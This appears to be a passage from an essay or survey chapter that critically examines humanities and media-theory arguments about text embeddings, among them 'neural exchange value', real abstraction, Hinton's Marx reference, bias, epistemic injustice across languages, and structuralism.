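Most of the researchers in the earlier sections asked whether a model assigns texts the right positions. Some scholars in media theory, the humanities and the study of language ask what happens to texts when a machine assigns them positions at all, and who benefits. They argue from concepts, history and close reading and seldom measure anything, so testing their arguments means laying out the premises and checking whether each step follows.

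### Neural exchange value

The broadest objection concerns commensurability, the property of being comparable on one common measure. Impett and Offert (2025), in *Vector Media*, a conference talk that preceded their April 2026 book of the same name, argue that critics of AI have studied training data too much and the form in which models represent it too little. They grant that data matter. ImageNet, an older collection of labelled photographs, presents the world as a set of single, factory-made consumer goods. But newer models turn text, images and sound alike into embeddings, and Impett and Offert think this has effects of its own, whatever the data. Their argument runs roughly like this:

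1. A multimodal model turns texts, pictures and sounds into vectors in one space.
2. A program can then compare any object in the space with any other.
3. Systems built on the space work with the vectors, so whatever made an object specific to its medium stops counting.
4. Cultural objects therefore acquire a new kind of value, "neural exchange value", by having a position in the space.

The name alludes to Karl Marx, who distinguished a good's use value (a coat keeps you warm) from its exchange value (a coat trades for twenty yards of linen). According to the publisher's summary on Abbey's page for *Vector Media*, "what matters is not what something is but that it can be embedded". In a later lecture with the same title, Offert (2025) describes cultural objects as fungible "commodities in a new neural economy".

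The first two steps are true, but the third is true of only part of a system. A search engine uses vectors to rank documents, but it then shows the documents themselves, so a person who opens a poem reads the poem. Documents that rank too low to appear are judged only by their vectors.

The fourth step, which compares embeddings with prices, is the weakest in the argument, because an embedding is more like a selective description than a price. A price is one number, so prices put all goods in a single order. If a coat is worth twenty yards of linen, and the linen is worth ten pounds of tea, then the coat is worth ten pounds of tea. Similarity between embeddings doesn't carry over in this way, since two texts can each have a cosine of 0.9 with a third but only 0.62 with each other. A price also keeps no information about the good itself, so nobody can tell whether £40 bought a coat or a week's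 groceries. Jha and colleagues, by contrast, partly reconstructed texts from their embeddings.

Placing things in an embedding space also doesn't make them fungible, that is, replaceable by one another without loss, as banknotes are. A music service that plays a similar song when it lacks the one you wanted treats songs as interchangeable, but that is a decision about how the service works, and a shop assistant could make the same decision without vectors.

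Part of the objection still holds. Cosine similarity puts every *pair* of texts on one scale, so two texts attacking the same bank can get the same score as two soup recipes, although the pairs are alike in unrelated ways. The scale does make different kinds of similarity commensurable, and objecting to this is a version of Goodman's complaint about similarity.

*Ethology of Latent Spaces* (2026) comes closer to testing by experiment the idea that the space has effects of its own. It examines where models that combine images and text place the notion of politics among works of art. An OpenAI model associated politics mainly with avant-garde movements. The paper classes this as "emergent bias", which nobody intended and which can't be traced directly to the statistics of the data. But the data may explain the result, because museums and critics write a great deal about the politics of avant-garde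 art. To rule this out, one would have to train models of different designs on the same data and show that they place politics differently.

### Real abstraction

Berry's March 2026 essay *Real Abstraction Without Exchange* connects embeddings to an older theory about where abstract thought comes from. Alfred Sohn-Rethel, a German economist and critical theorist, argued in a 1970 book that it comes from trade. People who swap a coat for linen ignore everything that makes the two goods different. They do this in practice, without noticing that they are abstracting, so Sohn-Rethel called it a "real abstraction". He hoped to explain very general concepts this way, and *Commodities and cognition*, which develops his hypothesis, lists abstract space, linear time, equality and quantity among them.

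Berry identifies three elements in the theory: things that differ in quality, a practical operation that sets the differences aside, and a shared abstract measure. He finds the same three in an embedding model. The encoder converts words about carpentry and words about philosophy into positions in one space. It sets their differences aside, as buyers and sellers used to do, but without a market. Berry calls the two structures "homologous", meaning that they share a form and don't merely resemble each other.

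But these three elements are easy to find elsewhere. A pair of scales takes coal and feathers, ignores everything except their weight, and gives a result in kilograms. If a shared form is enough, weighing is also an instance of the commodity form. Sohn-Rethel might have accepted this, since he traced abstract quantity itself to exchange, but the argument would then apply to all measurement and show nothing specific about embeddings. If a shared form isn't enough, something else must be added to the argument. For Sohn-Rethel this was the social act of exchange, which Berry says the encoder lacks.

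Berry replies that the social relation is still built into the design. He means partly that past human labour went into the system, which is true of most machines. He also argues that machine learning took its idea of a common measure from Marx, by way of Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning.

### What Hinton took from Marx

Berry credits Impett and Offert with the discovery, and the passage does exist. Hinton (1977), in *Relaxation and its Role in Vision*, his doctoral thesis at Edinburgh, describes a program that interprets a picture of overlapping rectangles as a puppet. One rectangle might be an arm or a leg, and each guess affects the others, so the program needs a way to weigh very different guesses against each other. Hinton recalls Marx's idea that goods must share some essence if they are to have prices. Hypotheses, he suggests, must also share some property if they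 are to have scores "according to which they are traded", and "the obvious candidate is probability". Each hypothesis with probability p gets the cost

c = −log p

and the best interpretation is the consistent set of hypotheses with the lowest total cost. Suppose one reading of the picture combines a guess with a probability of 0.9 and another with 0.5, while a rival reading combines two guesses of 0.7. With natural logarithms, the first reading costs about 0.80 and the second about 0.71. The second wins, although the first contains the single most likely guess.

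Hinton had read Marx and found the comparison useful, but this falls well short of showing that embeddings inherit the logic of the commodity. His scores rank rival guesses about a picture rather than giving words positions in a space. He used probability as his measure, as mathematicians had for three centuries, and the method would work the same without the sentence about Marx. *Optimal Perceptual Inference* (Hinton and Sejnowski, 1983) later proposed a different method for assigning probabilities, but again to hypotheses about a scene.

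Word embeddings instead came largely from the distributional hypothesis of the 1950s and the vectors that Gerard Salton used for document search in the 1970s. The closest counterpart to Hinton's scheme in current embedding models is probably the contrastive loss, in which candidate texts compete for a share of probability. This resemblance is mathematical and can also be explained without Marx.

One of Berry's footnotes weakens the case further. It notes that Frank Rosenblatt, who built the perceptron, an ancestor of today's neural networks, acknowledged the influence of Friedrich Hayek, an economist famous for defending markets. Berry takes this to mean that the commodity form and its critique are both present in the design. But if the influence of either Marx or Hayek can support the same conclusion, it's hard to see what influence would count against it.

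Even a clear line of descent wouldn't settle what embeddings do in society, because a tool's social function depends on how people use it now. Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, developed the idea of correlation while studying heredity, but a farmer who correlates rainfall with crop yields isn't practising eugenics. Evidence that archives, publishers or writers were changing what they keep or make to suit the models would support the critics. *Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research* (Klein, Martin and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Harvard's library is releasing its large collection of scanned out-of-copyright books because of their potential for training AI. Usefulness to models therefore already affects which texts become available, though in this case readers benefit too.

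Hinton also warned in his thesis that imposing a uniform scoring system on all of vision might discourage other kinds of inference. This warning is closer to the critics' concern than the passage on Marx.

### The reply from catalogues

An engineer can answer that every index and catalogue makes unlike things comparable. A library numbers sermons and cookbooks in the same sequence, and few people think this turns them into commodities. Comparison is also the purpose of embeddings. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) welcomes them because they give psychologists and sociologists a common way to encode patterns in many media, though it adds that the mathematical framework is neither unified across models nor final.

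This is a good reply to the claim that embeddings introduced commensurability, but a poor defence of any particular embedding space, because catalogues carry values too. Melvil Dewey's 1876 library classification gave most of the numbers for religion to Christianity and put all other religions into the last ten. Librarians could see this, argue about it and revise the scheme, because each class has a number and a name. Embeddings have no named classes, so nobody can look up how a model has classified a text. Comparability itself is therefore less of a problem than the difficulty of inspecting or disputing how embeddings compare texts.

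### Proximity in place of definition and truth

In *Vector Theory*, an essay from February 2026, Berry argues that vector spaces change how meaning is defined. Older computing defined something by drawing a boundary between it and what it is not, whereas a vector space defines it by its location. The meaning of "justice" is then its position relative to "fairness", "law" and "revenge". Berry argues that truth changes too, because two ideas count as compatible if they point in roughly the same direction.

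The contrast between boundaries and locations is overstated. Training pushes some texts apart and pulls others together, so a trained embedding space does contain distinctions, but they have no fixed boundaries and aren't written down anywhere.

A search engine that returns a page close to the query does not check whether the page is correct. Closeness is also a poor measure of whether two statements are compatible, because many models handle negation badly. Berry's point that proximity is not verification is therefore a fair warning to developers who check a chatbot's answers by embedding distance.

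He goes further and argues that language models can't tell facts from frequent word patterns because nothing at the level of the vectors marks the difference. This doesn't follow. A calculator adds correctly even though nothing in a single transistor marks the difference between a right and a wrong sum. What a system can distinguish depends on how its parts work together, and we find out by testing it.

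*Vector Theory* mixes claims that evidence could overturn with others that are ways of describing the systems.

| Claim | Possible test | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions about similarity come overwhelmingly from Anglophone, Western text | Compare training mixtures, then retrain with different ones | English makes up 28.7% of one documented mixture and 49.4% of another, which is also 44.4% Chinese |
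| "Iranian" can easily end up near "conflict" and "terrorism" | Measure its neighbours in models of named news sources | Plausible, but Berry gives no measurements |
| Training on text written by models makes neglected regions emptier | Retrain over several generations and compare | Unclear for embeddings; questions written by a model helped search in Tajik |
| Meaning is now position | None, since this is a description | Depends on whether it helps people notice things |
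| The space limits what people can think | None as it stands; one could test whether people who use a search tool write about fewer ideas | None |

The first claim may be closer to the truth than those percentages suggest, because the language models were trained on undisclosed text and some of the training pairs were translated from English. But a mostly English corpus doesn't prove that the resulting measure of similarity is English, because the labels and the benchmark also shape the distances. Retraining would separate these influences, and critics and engineers could agree on the experiment in advance.

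Berry leaves open whether his theory is new or only restates in critical language what engineers already know. His claims about geometry seem closer to restatement. His questions about who selects the data and who profits do add something, because they can't be answered mathematically.

### Who owns the space

Berry names OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic as owners of the spaces in which machines now compute meaning. He adds that the companies that train a model decide its geometry, while the people who use it can only read positions from it.

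The claim that a few Western firms own the geometry of text embedding models is mostly wrong. Anyone can download E5, Qwen3 Embedding or F2LLM-v2, and small teams have adapted E5 for Tajik and Slovak. The claim is stronger if it is about dependence rather than legal ownership, because those teams still built on another group's embedding space, and even F2LLM-v2 started from an Alibaba language model. Alibaba is Chinese, so concentration among a few companies is a separate complaint from Western dominance, and fixing one could leave the other in place.

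Engineers can also reply that developers can retrain or replace a bad embedding space. Blair and colleagues used just 750 examples to change how a model handles opinions. Replacing a model is more work, because embeddings from two models aren't directly comparable, so the operator has to embed every stored document again. This is easy for a small archive but expensive for a web search engine.

But this reply concerns what the operator can do. A shopkeeper whose page ranks low in a search, or an applicant whose résumé never reaches a recruiter, can't retrain the model and usually can't find out which one the operator uses, so open weights don't help them much. They would need a right to have the ranking examined, which is more a legal and institutional question than a technical one.

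### What people mean by bias

Much of the technical work in this field is about "bias". In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and Daumé (2020) examined how the word was used in 146 papers on bias in language technology. The motivations given for the work were often vague, inconsistent and lacking in moral reasoning, although calling something a bias already implies that it is wrong. The methods often didn't fit the motivations, and few papers engaged with relevant research in other fields. Even papers on the same task used different notions of bias, according to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)*.

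Blodgett and colleagues recommend that researchers state which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom, and why. They also recommend that research start from the experience of the people a system affects and consider how language and social hierarchy reinforce each other.

The first recommendation works well as a test. Résumé screening passes easily, because the harm is that an employer never sees a qualified applicant. The WEAT result that male names lie closer to career words than female names do doesn't pass by itself, because someone still has to name a system that uses this association and a person who is harmed by it. This may be part of why WEAT scores predict the behaviour of finished systems so poorly. A sociologist who studies how a society thought about class doesn't need to name a victim, but would do better to avoid the word "bias".

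A related argument from media theory questions debiasing itself. It holds that when Bolukbasi and colleagues decided that "programmer" should relate to "woman" as it does to "man", they changed the embedding space to fit a view of which meanings are acceptable, rather than correcting an error. The argument also compares model training to schooling. Benchmarks work like standard examinations, which Michel Foucault described as a way of making pupils comparable and normal. Feedback from users and paid raters works more like the continuous adjustment that Gilles Deleuze expected to replace the classroom. Both narrow what a model is likely to express, and a few companies do most of the adjusting.

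The comparison with examinations suits embedding models well, since developers choose training recipes by benchmark score, but continuous feedback is a better comparison for chatbots. Bolukbasi and colleagues would probably accept the main premise, because they admitted that their list of gender-neutral words was partly subjective.

Such adjustments need not be equally suspect. Removing "homemaker" as the counterpart of "programmer" and blocking every mention of a war both shape which meanings are acceptable, but most people would defend the first and object to the second. The theory describes only what the two have in common, so it can't explain this difference, which depends on who is harmed and how.

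### Words that English lacks

Swahili has separate words for rice in the field (*mpunga*), in the shop (*mchele*) and on the plate (*wali*), where English has one. Paula Helm and colleagues argued in 2024 that language technology handles such differences unequally. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) summarises their concept of "language modeling bias" as meaning that systems are precise in the languages of dominant groups but much worse at representing concepts that matter to marginalised groups. Helm and colleagues consider this an epistemic injustice, a wrong done to people in their capacity as knowers.

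The philosopher Miranda Fricker introduced the term "epistemic injustice" in 2007 and distinguished two forms. In testimonial injustice, a listener believes someone less because of who they are. In hermeneutical injustice, people's experience is poorly understood because the shared stock of concepts has gaps. A standard example is sexual harassment before it had a name. *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?* (2025), a study of Bengali, applies both forms to language technology. It likens testimonial injustice to a model giving a sentence a lower score because it mentions a particular gender, religion or nationality.

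Some steps in this argument are more secure than others. Languages certainly have words that others lack. A shared space probably blurs some of them, for the same reason that it may merge the Indonesian words for older and younger siblings. But the best measurements of what alignment erases come from chatbots and concern facts about local life, such as emergency numbers. A text embedding model also processes whole passages, so the surrounding words may restore what a single word loses. In "I burned the rice", for example, the verb shows that the rice was being cooked.

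It is harder to say whether the loss wrongs speakers *as knowers*. Swahili speakers have the concept of uncooked rice, and a search engine doesn't change that. The gap is in the system, so their situation differs from that of someone who had no words for what her employer was doing. The harm is that other people don't take up a distinction these speakers already have, and shared tools don't represent it. The comparison with testimonial injustice is also loose. A low sentiment score isn't disbelief, although a program that ranks job applicants lower because of their names comes fairly close to it.

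*Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (2024) describes a third kind of injustice, "hermeneutical access injustice", which fits search better. It occurs when a system gives people different or worse information because of their identity, for example because they speak a language that developers have treated as a low priority. This claim does not depend on a theory about untranslatable words, and the evidence for it is good. Some embedding models that do well in Indonesian fail badly in Lao, so a Lao speaker who relies on one will miss answers that exist. The paper attributes such gaps to differences in political power between language groups, and the gap between Dutch and Bengali in the training data offers some support for this.

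### Eight provocations

In 2025, Klein and colleagues, who work mostly in the humanities, released eight "provocations", or short claims, about generative AI, which they revised in January 2026. Several of the claims apply equally to embeddings.

One criticism is that AI research defines culture too narrowly. Developers usually equate a culture with a country, a language or a religion. In the humanities, the word also covers the works and practices that a group produces, and in that sense the training data and the model are also part of culture. This is a fair criticism of many experiments in this field, which compare sixteen countries or a dozen languages because those are easy to label. Such tests can't detect a difference between two generations in one city. Still, comparing countries has revealed real differences, and a vaguer concept of culture would be harder to measure.

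Some critics also claim that AI can never be representative, because every dataset reflects somebody's choices and some voices are permanently missing, either because nobody recorded them or because others destroyed the record. Historians of slavery have developed ways to mark such gaps without inventing what might have filled them. Klein and colleagues therefore advise researchers to "abandon the chase" for a representative dataset and to document the perspective of the one they have. No dataset can represent everyone, but this advice goes too far. A dataset with a million Bengali samples would represent Bengali speakers better than one with 87,787, and a developer could use the impossibility of perfect representation as an excuse to stop at the smaller number.

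Berry treats regions of the space that no data fill as a form of exclusion, which suggests that including more communities would help. Klein and colleagues' claim about openness complicates this argument, because they point out that some communities don't want to be included on those terms. Writers of fan fiction publish on the open web but expect only fellow fans to read them. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, uses a licence that keeps its language data and models under Māori control. Adding data from such communities can reduce their exclusion but wrong them in another way if other people make the decision.

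These examples also suggest that smaller groups, not just giant companies, can build a space. Klein and colleagues recommend small models made for one purpose with the help of experts. The historian Miguel Escobar Varela is adapting a Southeast Asian model to transcribe a hundred years of Malay newspapers. The literary scholar Ted Underwood and colleagues are developing a language model trained only on nineteenth-century English to run experiments on the past. Neither project competes with a general search engine, and Klein and colleagues say that limited access to computing power still favours large firms.

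### Support for structuralism

Other scholars in the humanities welcome these models because they seem to confirm structuralism, Saussure's relational view of meaning. Most linguists abandoned that view decades ago. In 2023 Underwood called language models "a triumph for cultural theory", according to the newsletter essay *the third Yes*. He compared a model's internal system to Saussure's *langue*, the shared system of a language, and each response to *parole*, a particular act of speech. A reviewer writes in *Computation and its Connotations* that word2vec was the clearest vindication of Saussure yet, because only a vector's relation to other vectors matters.

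Leif Weatherby's *Language Machines* (2025), the book under review, is the fullest statement of this view. As Manley explains in an interview with him, Weatherby argues that large language models have separated language from cognition, much as one would expect from structuralist theory. He prefers to study what the models produce as language and culture, and considers it a mistake to ask whether the machine thinks, as both enthusiasts and sceptics tend to do. He calls this mistake "remainder humanism", the habit of defending as human whatever machines can't yet do. Kirschenbaum (2025), in *Matthew Kirschenbaum reviews Language Machines*, quotes him as granting that language isn't the same as thought or meaning, although he can only convey this in language.

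The models show that relations between words carry far more information than many linguists expected, but this doesn't show that meaning *consists* of those relations. Someone with a table of distances between towns can redraw the map without visiting any of them, except for its orientation and whether it is a mirror image. That doesn't make a town merely a set of distances from other towns. The table also depends on someone having measured the roads, just as the training text depends on writers who were mostly describing the world they lived in.

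Current embedding models are also an imperfect test of the theory, because their makers add labelled pairs, translations and human ratings, which bring in judgements from outside the text. Saussure also held that a word's value depends on how it differs from other words, but word vectors record which words can replace each other better than which words oppose each other. They place "fast" near "slow", for example, because the two fit the same sentences.

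*Spaces of Meaning* (Gavin, Jennings and colleagues, 2019) makes more modest use of the same idea, without depending on any theory of meaning. It combines word vectors with the history of concepts, a field that the German historian Reinhart Koselleck shaped. In this sense, several words can share a concept that none of them matches exactly, as "rubbish", "trash", "waste" and "junk" do. In a small example, the team counts how often words occur near "art" and near "nature". "Creativity" occurs four times near "art" and once near "nature", while "science" occurs twice near "art" and four times near "nature", so the cosine between their vectors is 0.65. "Humans" lies between them and belongs to both groups.

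The team then returns from the whole corpus to a single text, John Dryden's satire *MacFlecknoe*, and uses a model of early English books to study the concept of wit in the poem. Distances in the model suggest connections, and a reader who knows the period decides which of them matter in the poem. Critics of Koselleck such as Quentin Skinner doubt that anyone can separate a concept from its context in this way, and returning to the text at least partly answers their objection.

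Saussure's *langue* is the language system of one community at one time. A web-scale model mixes text from different centuries and countries with machine translations, so it's unclear whose system its embedding space would describe. With early English books or Underwood's nineteenth-century corpus, a historian can say fairly definitely that the system belongs to the people who got into print.
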